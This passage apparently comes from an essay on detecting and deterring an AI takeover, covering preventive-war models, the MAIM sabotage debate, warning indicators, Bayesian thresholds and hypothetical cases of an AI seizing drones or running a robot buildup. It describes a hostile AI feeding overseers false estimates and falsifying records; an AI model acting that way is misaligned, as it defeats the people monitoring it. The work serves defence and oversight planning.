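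Countries rarely attack to stop a buildup, even when the target is weak. Bélanger (2018) observes that the United States has not often attacked nuclear facilities to stop a country from getting the bomb, despite the danger and the large shift in power involved. Six well-known cases cannot show how often inaction is a mistake, because people remember the buildups that ended badly. Many other buildups, such as Japan's plutonium stock, have not led to an attack on anyone.

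### When a threat of force deters a buildup

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that is considering a military buildup and a rival that might attack to prevent it. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in arms. If the rival can see that decision perfectly, there is peace, because the builder expects to be attacked before it can benefit and so does not arm. If the rival might miss the decision, the builder may try to present the new balance of power as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

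The logic has two conditions, which a simplified version makes easier to see. Let S be the power the builder would gain at the rival's expense, C the cost of war to the rival, L the builder's loss if the rival attacks, k the cost of the buildup, and p the chance that the rival notices in time. Then:

the threat is credible only if S > C

the builder gives up if p ≥ (S − k) ÷ (S + L)

Suppose S is 50, C is 15, L is 40 and k is 5. The rival would rather fight than accept the shift, so it can deter the buildup if it has at least a 50% chance of noticing it. If C were 60 instead, the rival would lose more from war than from the shift, so it would never attack, and even perfect monitoring would not deter the buildup. The silo fields were probably such a case.

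The rival may also have to decide whether to attack when it has seen no buildup. Attacking makes sense if it thinks the chance of a hidden buildup is above C ÷ S, which is 30% here. Suppose it first put the chance at 40%. If its monitoring catches half of all buildups and has found nothing, the chance falls to 25%, so it holds back. If its monitoring catches only a fifth, the chance is still 35% and it attacks, even though the other state is probably innocent. The United States was in roughly this position when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Better monitoring therefore prevents some wars by making a lack of evidence more reassuring.

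Mistakes are more likely when an attacker loses less by attacking. If the rival lost only 5 from war, it would attack at any suspicion above 10%, and the better monitoring would no longer stop it from attacking.

This version treats the buildup as a single step, but Germany and China each took many. Suppose the shift of 50 comes in ten equal steps, and an attack would prevent the remaining steps but not reverse the earlier ones. The longer the rival waits, the more confidence it then needs to justify attacking.

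| Steps already taken | Shift still to come | Confidence needed before an attack makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30% |
| Four | 30 | 50% |
| Seven | 15 | 100% |
| Eight | 10 | An attack never makes sense |

The evidence usually improves with each step, but the builder's position does too. A rival that starts at 20% confidence and reaches 45% after four steps is never confident enough to justify an attack, even though it may be certain by the eighth step. In practice, attacking would also do the rival more harm as the builder's forces grow, which raises the confidence it needs. The table would be too pessimistic if an attack could destroy what the builder had already made, as the attack in Syria did.

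An innocent explanation for a buildup makes it harder for a rival to be sure the buildup is hostile during the early steps, when an attack would be worth most. *Hedging for Better Bets* models states that are unsure whether their interests conflict, and finds that preventive war is rational only when the rising state's goals are known to be incompatible with the other's. It also finds that limited containment makes a rising state's cooperative behaviour more credible, because a hostile state then gains less by faking it. Mild restrictions therefore give a government an option between trust and war.

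### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others by building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The attacks could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks to bombing data centres. Expecting this should deter states from trying. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

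In the model, losing to such an AI would be so bad that S exceeds the cost of almost any war. Deterrence would then depend on whether rivals notice the project in time and whether sabotage works. Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly optimistic that rivals would notice, since a very large project is easy to spot in satellite images. They also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, so that nobody attacks a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

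AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes this optimism. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but an AI project can also advance through better algorithms, which leave little visible evidence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report, or in too many laboratories for them to follow. In the essay's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, concludes that China is racing ahead, and sabotages the project. Because each side would know that the other might attack on suspicion, both would have a reason to attack first.

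For the threat to work, rivals must also be able to see when a line has been crossed. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects would take months and be discernible. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this line comes as late as possible and that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment of crossing. MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular, because states are supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

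Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises the essay describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and AI development continued on both sides at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

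Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it would be hard to establish who had carried out an attack, and asks whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Britain's record in the 1930s is evidence against relying on that. It had identified its most dangerous potential enemy but did little for years, because ministers doubted that the danger was imminent or that they could afford to confront it. Governments might act faster over AI, but only if they shared Hendrycks and Khoja's view of the stakes.

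*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able enough to sabotage it, and that governments can improve both abilities. They could let each other monitor their projects, and they could keep their AI infrastructure small so that a breakout would take longer. MIRI would impose a ban much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Both are easier to observe than an algorithm, but banning them would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

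A threat of sabotage might work better against an industrial buildup than against AI research, because factories and power stations are large and take time to build. But the threat can only deter the government that hosts the factories, and if a hostile AI is running them, that government may not know it has anything to stop. Fear of sabotage could even help the AI. A state that expected attacks would want to guard its data centres and robot plants and give them their own power supplies, which would later make an AI harder to shut down.

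### Which obstacles an AI-run buildup would raise

The cases share four obstacles to action: small steps, a legitimate explanation, the cost of acting and divided allies.

A legitimate explanation would probably be the most serious obstacle to opposing an AI-run buildup. Hitler's excuses became less convincing with each step, and the guns that appeared on China's islands contradicted Xi's assurance. An AI that built factories under a government programme might never have to give a false reason for them, so the evidence of its intent might not grow stronger with each step as it did in the 1930s.

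Small steps would be most likely to avoid opposition if growth were slow. If industry doubled every year, each annual budget would look like a larger version of the last, and officials who had approved one increase would find it hard to explain why the next was different. If it doubled every two weeks, it would roughly quadruple between monthly meetings, too much to pass as a small step. Officials would be more likely to recognise the danger but would have much less time to respond.

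Acting against the buildup would be easier at first than in any of the six cases. A government can close a factory on its own territory without starting a war, and a young buildup could do little to retaliate. Acting would become harder as jobs, investors and the army came to depend on the machines, and later the machines might be able to fight back.

The model implies that a government should act on weak evidence while acting would do little harm. If losing control to an AI would be as bad as closing 10,000 factories, then closing a suspicious factory is worthwhile when the chance that it is hostile exceeds one in 10,000. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, a flagged project had a 1.9% chance of being hostile, almost 200 times higher. Governments rarely reason this way. Officials who closed 51 factories would have to defend at least 50 mistakes, and if they had prevented a disaster,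 nobody would see it.

Errors like those of British intelligence would also be a danger, especially if officials relied on an AI for their estimates. A hostile AI could report that the buildup was small while people could still stop it, and later that it was too strong to oppose. Both reports would discourage action, as similar estimates did in Britain.

Allies would have reasons to disagree. Some countries would host the factories or own shares in them, and a rival's demand to shut the factories down might look like an attempt to win the economic race. People in every country would share an interest in preventing a takeover, but they would first have to agree that one was coming, as the allies failed to do over Ukraine.

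The response would also depend on where the buildup happened. Foreign governments might bomb factories in a small country without nuclear weapons, as Israel bombed the Syrian reactor. Bombing factories in the United States or China would carry the same risk of nuclear war that ruled out an attack on the silo fields. Foreign governments could offer evidence and threaten sanctions, but the host government would have to stop the buildup, and it might have approved the factories itself.

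## Combining indicators and fixing responses in advance

Governments that argue about each sign as it appears can use up their warning time before they agree on anything. They can save some of that time by deciding beforehand which signs to watch for and how to respond to each. Intelligence services have worked on how to choose such signs since the early Cold War.

### Indicator lists

In the 1950s, American intelligence agencies listed the steps that the Soviet Union and its allies might take before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo worked on such warnings for about 25 years, and her *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which began as a classified textbook in the early 1970s, explains that analysts drew on three sources: what every army must do before it attacks, such as supplying its troops; the enemy's military doctrine; and its behaviour in recent crises. A hostile AI would have no published doctrine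 and no record of past wars or crises to study, so a list for an AI takeover has to rest mostly on what any attacker would need.

The American list eventually had 123 indicators. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tested whether such indicators could tell one kind of threat from another. They used 28 of the indicators and seven possible explanations, ranging from a surprise attack on the United States to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five experienced people scored how far each indicator supported each explanation, from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). The scorers agreed closely on many indicators, and some of their disagreements disappeared once they settled what the explanations meant.

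In a smaller test with eight of the indicators, general war and limited war produced clearly different patterns, but limited war and guerrilla war looked almost the same. An indicator is therefore useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. For a hostile buildup, the main rival explanation is an economic boom. Fast growth fits both, so it would score close to zero, while a plant that kept running after people ordered it to stop would score +2 for hostility. The experiment's main weakness was that the judges considered each indicator alone and ignored how likely anyone was to detect it.

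Grabo warns that ticking off indicators on a list has never produced a warning by itself. Even a major mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the listed actions, and the best intelligence service will see fewer still. She also found it misleading to sort indicators by how long before an attack they should appear. Some Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May, but in 1956 the Soviet army took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt.

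She recommends keeping a chronology that lists every odd event by the date it happened, not the date it was reported. For example, Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach in September 2026, two months after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, but the breach happened before that attack and after the probing of Hugging Face in May. An analyst using the chronology would see three episodes in about ten weeks, all involving OpenAI's agents.

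### Why surprise succeeds despite warning

According to the publisher's summary of *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the 1941 Japanese attack, several government agencies each had some of the evidence that an attack was coming, but nobody at the centre put it together. Some of it was lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese attack elsewhere, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. About an hour before the attack, radar operators in Hawaii reported approaching aircraft, but the officer on duty assumed they were American.

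In his foreword to the book, Thomas Schelling blames "a poverty of expectations", meaning that people watch for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, see a similar gap today. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that defence planning covers hostile states and groups of people but overlooks an AI acting on its own, which might be impossible to deter.

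The political scientist Richard Betts found that leaders often received clear warnings and failed to act on them, so better intelligence collection would not have solved every case. The publisher's account of Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982) gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion but thought he could prevent it by not taking defensive measures that might provoke Hitler. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes Schelling, who thought people tend to wait until they are certain a crisis has arrived, when they can seldom do much about it.

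According to a paper from INSS (2024), an Israeli security research institute, every time an attacker in the 20th century decided to go ahead with a surprise attack at the start of a war, the attack achieved surprise. If so, individual bias or groupthink cannot explain why some attacks achieved surprise and others didn't, because all of them did. But an attacker who sees that the victim is ready may call off the attack, so a list of attacks that went ahead leaves out many warnings that worked.

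### The false alarm of May 1973

Israel had a costly false alarm in the spring of 1973, when reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, spent millions of dollars preparing the army for war, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. Egypt did not attack, which made Zeira look right and the preparations look wasteful.

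In October Zeira again thought war unlikely. Five of the six senior analysts in his agency who covered Egypt and Syria considered it certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders did not know this. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line, according to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even 2019). Israel had planned to call up its reserves at least two days before any war, but it began a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

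The May alert was only one cause. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) notes that Israeli intelligence was also watching for the wrong signs. It expected Egypt to begin with a large bombing campaign and so monitored its airfields, while Egypt planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal. Egypt had also held yearly exercises near the canal, so the troop movements had an innocent explanation. Israel had fixed its response in advance but made it depend on a clear warning that never came.

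Copple therefore recommends building military plans around ambiguous warning. She describes a meeting at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous warning and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

A warning may also be correct when issued but look false later. Grabo recalls in *Warning Intelligence* that Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. By May 1940 the earlier warnings had caused so much disbelief that the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces. A record of false alarms should therefore note whether investigators found an innocent cause or merely saw nothing happen.

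### Indicators for both routes

The table combines signs from both routes. Each sign has a named party responsible for tracking it, because a sign may be missed if everyone assumes somebody else is tracking it.

| Route | What is measured | Who holds the data | How often it updates | Innocent event that sets it off | Response it should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Intruders in networks that control weapons or their supplies | Military network staff | Continuously | Ordinary spying, a security test | Save the logs; confirm orders by a separate channel |
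| Seizure | AI agents acting against military or security systems outside their task | AI developers | Whenever developers review records; daily at best | A badly configured test | Suspend the agent; telephone the target the same day |
| Seizure | Physical counts of weapons and ammunition | Base staff | Daily | A clerical error | Recount with a second team; hold all movements |
| Seizure | Whether weapons obey routine test orders | Crews on site | Daily or weekly | A faulty radio | Ground the unit until a person has inspected it |
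| Seizure | Movements and software updates that nobody announced | A separate movements office | Within minutes | Late paperwork | Challenge the commander; lock fuel and ammunition stores |
| Seizure | Share of weapons that depend on one supplier's software | Defence ministry | Yearly | Planned modernisation | Delay further purchases until a second control system exists |
| Buildup | Machines that one controller can command | Robot register, manufacturers | Monthly | A merger, a large rental fleet | Inspect at a preset total; require a shutdown drill at a higher one |
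| Buildup | New buildings and cooling equipment | Satellite companies | Every five days for coarse images, less often for sharp ones | Ordinary expansion | Compare with permits; visit the site |
| Buildup | Night-time power use compared with daytime use | Utilities | Daily | A new night shift | Visit the site at night |
| Buildup | Orders for scarce parts beyond what the buyer can use | Parts makers | With each order | Resale, an unfinished plant | Hold delivery until the buyer explains |
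| Buildup | Output compared with sales | Auditors, tax authorities | Quarterly | Stockpiling | Count the machines on site |
| Buildup | Minutes a plant takes to stop in a drill | Inspectors | Quarterly | A maintenance fault | Allow no expansion until a repeat drill succeeds |

The signs differ in how much time they leave to respond. Jablonski (2019), in slides for actuaries, rates indicators by how early they appear and how well they single out one outcome. The slides say that more than six months' warning allows a planned response, while one to three months allows only a quick one. Most of the seizure signs would leave much less than a month, so people must be able to respond without calling a meeting.

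### Choosing a threshold

Once several signs are available, someone has to decide how many should trigger a response. Suppose six indicators cover one route. In any month, each has a 5% chance of going off innocently and a 30% chance of going off if a real attempt is under way. If the signs are independent, the choice looks like this:

| Signs required in the same month | Months with a false alarm | Chance of catching a real attempt in a given month |
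|---|---|---|
| One or more | About three a year | 88% |
| Two or more | One every two and a half years | 58% |
| Three or more | One every 37 years | 26% |

A strict rule almost eliminates false alarms but misses a real attempt in three months out of four. Real signs are also less independent than assumed in the table, because a boom or a large military exercise could set off several at once. False alarms under the stricter rules would therefore be more common than the table shows.

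People watching for a takeover can set a different threshold for each response. One sign can trigger a check that takes little effort, two can trigger restrictions that are easy to undo, and a disruptive response can require more. American missile-warning systems worked roughly this way. By one count, they produced 20,784 false indications of attack between 1977 and 1984, about seven a day. Staff dismissed most of them quickly and examined just over 5% further.

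Counting signs treats them all alike, although some are much stronger evidence than others. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability as evidence arrives, weights each one. Analysts start with the odds that an attempt is under way and multiply them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a sign appears in a real attempt than in a harmless case:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

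Grabo describes a study that applied this method to the evidence American analysts had before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In mid-September the estimated odds were more than three to one against the Soviet Union putting strategic missiles in Cuba. About three weeks later, when American analysts were still roughly a week away from finding the missiles, the odds had become even. This was not a positive finding, but the estimated risk had risen sharply within three weeks.

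This was a reconstruction, and the people who chose the likelihood ratios may have known the outcome. Grabo also observes that an analyst who dislikes the result can lower the inputs. She values the method mainly because it makes people examine each piece of evidence and say where they disagree.

When the possible harm is very large, even a small chance of it can justify acting, for example by closing a suspicious factory. Grabo thinks that in December 1941 even an estimated 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have persuaded commanders to disperse the fleet. But she opposes always assuming the worst, because an intelligence service that did so would soon lose credibility. Thresholds for disruptive responses therefore have to reflect how many false alarms people will tolerate before they start ignoring warnings.

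*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who can alert a decision maker now or wait until more is known. Waiting for better evidence reduces the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to respond. Reversible measures make this choice easier, because people can begin them while still collecting evidence.

The two worked cases below use hypothetical thresholds of 1% for a check, 5% for reversible restrictions and 25% for a full stop. At exactly 25%, three in four stops would be mistakes, so the stops must be brief enough for people to accept that error rate.

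### Fixing responses in advance

A threshold based on growth rate will miss a slow buildup. If an alarm goes off only when a robot fleet grows by more than 10% in a month, a fleet that grows by 6% a month will never trigger it, even though that fleet will double each year and be 33 times larger after five years. A threshold based on total size will catch the buildup. If officials decide beforehand how to respond when the fleet reaches that size, they don't have to explain why the latest small step is worse than the one before.

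Several governments and AI developers have made commitments of this kind, with mixed results.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to specified abilities in its models. In May 2025 it applied the next level of safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That commitment largely held, although about a week earlier the company had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The policy also promised a pause if safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, but Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. In April 2025 its competitor OpenAI added a clause to its own policy that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

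In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report any AI training run that used more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was clear, but a new president could revoke the order with a signature, and President Trump did so in January 2025.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a stronger mechanism. If a member of the deal complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. The response was almost automatic once started, but the three countries started it six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

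President Obama's warning to Syria was less specific. In August 2012 he said that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to approve a strike, but Congress never voted on it. Syria agreed, under the threat of force, to give up its declared chemical weapons.

These cases are too few to support a firm rule, but they have similar weak points. A response is less reliable if the person who promised it can cancel it, or if someone must make a difficult decision before it begins. Responses to an industrial buildup would be more reliable if a law set the threshold, a measurement triggered the response, and stopping it required a public vote.

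Some proposals for AI use very low, simple limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site, so an inspector who found 17 would not need to prove what they were for. No government has adopted the plan, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing. They also expect algorithms to improve, allowing the same amount of computation to train more capable models, so officials would have to revise any such limit regularly.

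### A captured drone fleet

Suppose an army keeps 240 armed drones, split evenly among four bases and all using one supplier's maintenance software. Each drone needs new permission to operate every 24 hours, starting at midnight, and lands if permission doesn't arrive. Analysts initially estimate a one in 1,000 chance that somebody is preparing to seize the drones.

| Date in 2031 | Event | Time since first sign | Estimated chance | Response |
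|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The supplier finds an intruder in its maintenance network (likelihood ratio 20) | None | 2% | Save the logs; crews confirm test orders by telephone |
| 12 March | Two bases find the same intruder (likelihood ratio 10) | 9 days | 17% | Move ammunition to separate stores; renew permissions every six hours |
| 16 March | Three bases finish moving their ammunition | 13 days | 17% | Continue at the fourth base |
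| 18 March, 02:10 | All 60 drones at the fourth base take off | 15 days | Close to certain | |
| 02:14 | The movements office sees that nobody announced the flight | 15 days | Close to certain | Telephone the base |
| 02:22 | The crew confirms that nobody gave the order | 15 days | Close to certain | Withhold all permissions; lock the fuel depots |
| 06:00 | The last permissions expire and the drones land | 15 days | Close to certain | Troops secure the drones |
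| 27 March | Investigators establish that an AI was responsible | 24 days | | Shut down the AI's remaining copies |

The second discovery gets a lower likelihood ratio than the first because one spy could be responsible for both. With a 17% probability that the intruder plans to seize weapons, there is still about a five in six chance that it has no plan to seize anything. Moving ammunition is tedious, but the crews can reverse it within days.

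These restrictions account for most of the difference. The seized drones fly for three hours and 50 minutes. Without the shorter permissions, they would have kept flying until midnight, almost 22 hours after take-off. If the army had waited for certainty, the AI could have launched 240 armed drones instead of 60. The duty officer acts 12 minutes after take-off, nine days before anyone knows who was responsible.

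The plan would not protect whatever the 60 drones hit in their first few minutes. It might also bring the attack forward, since an AI in the maintenance network could see the ammunition leaving. Grabo warns of the same problem between states, where a large military response may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. The army could reduce this risk by moving the ammunition at all four bases on the same day, or by always storing it separately.

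### A fast-growing robot maker

In the other case, a company owns 10,000 robots on 1 January 2031 and doubles that number every six months. Officials put the danger level at 320,000, which the company would reach after five doublings, on 1 July 2033. A law requires an inspection at 20,000 robots and a shutdown drill at 40,000. Analysts again begin with a chance of one in 1,000.

| Date | Event | Robots | Time since first sign | Estimated chance | Response |
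|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2031 | The register shows the first threshold (likelihood ratio 19) | 20,000 | None | 1.9% | Schedule an inspection |
| 20 July 2031 | Inspectors find 4,000 robots with no customer and no job (likelihood ratio 5) | 21,500 | 19 days | 9% | An outside auditor counts robots leaving the plant; suppliers report large orders |
| 1 January 2032 | The register shows the second threshold | 40,000 | 6 months | 9% | Order a shutdown drill |
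| 15 January 2032 | One of three halls runs for 40 minutes after people press the switch (likelihood ratio 10) | 42,000 | 6.5 months | 49% | Stop all expansion; close the hall |
| 28 February 2032 | An independent electrician finds a backup battery that nobody had connected to the switch; a repeat drill succeeds | 42,000 | 8 months | Below 9% | Reopen the hall |

This alarm turns out to be false, and the company loses 44 days of growth because of the stop, but stopping may still have been the right decision. On 15 January, 17 and a half months remained before the danger level, enough for a nine-month response with more than eight months to spare. The last day to begin such a response would have been 1 October 2032, when the company would have had about 113,000 robots. Without a fixed trigger, officials could have spent 2032 debating whether each month's growth was normal.

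In this case, inspectors found 4,000 idle robots in July, but the rule did not require a drill until the fleet reached 40,000, more than five months later. A better law would require a drill within weeks of any suspicious finding, whatever the size of the fleet.

Officials should record the false alarm without immediately raising the threshold. At an estimated probability of 49%, about half of such stops should be unnecessary. Ten unnecessary stops in a row would have about a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the estimates were correct, so analysts would then have good reason to lower their likelihood ratios. Compensating the company for lost output would make the next stop easier to order.

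### When the watchers rely on AI

Both cases assume the records are accurate, but an AI may collect the data, run the register or write the analysis. If that AI shares the goals or faults of the AI under suspicion, its reports cannot reassure anyone.

Independent sources limit this problem. The four checks at Minot failed together because everyone shared one belief, and two sources that rely on the same AI model could also fail together. Israel's leaders had a similar problem in 1973 when they relied on a single intelligence estimate. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended making room for more diverse and dissenting views.

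People can look for falsified records by checking a sample. Suppose someone has falsified the readings from 100 of a utility's 1,000 industrial meters. An inspector who picks 20 meters at random and reads them in person has an 88% chance of finding at least one false reading. If only ten are false, the chance falls to 18%, and the inspector would have to read about 260 meters to have a 95% chance. Sampling therefore takes little work when falsification is widespread, but much more when only a few records are altered. Inspectors who suspect a particular plant should read its meter directly.
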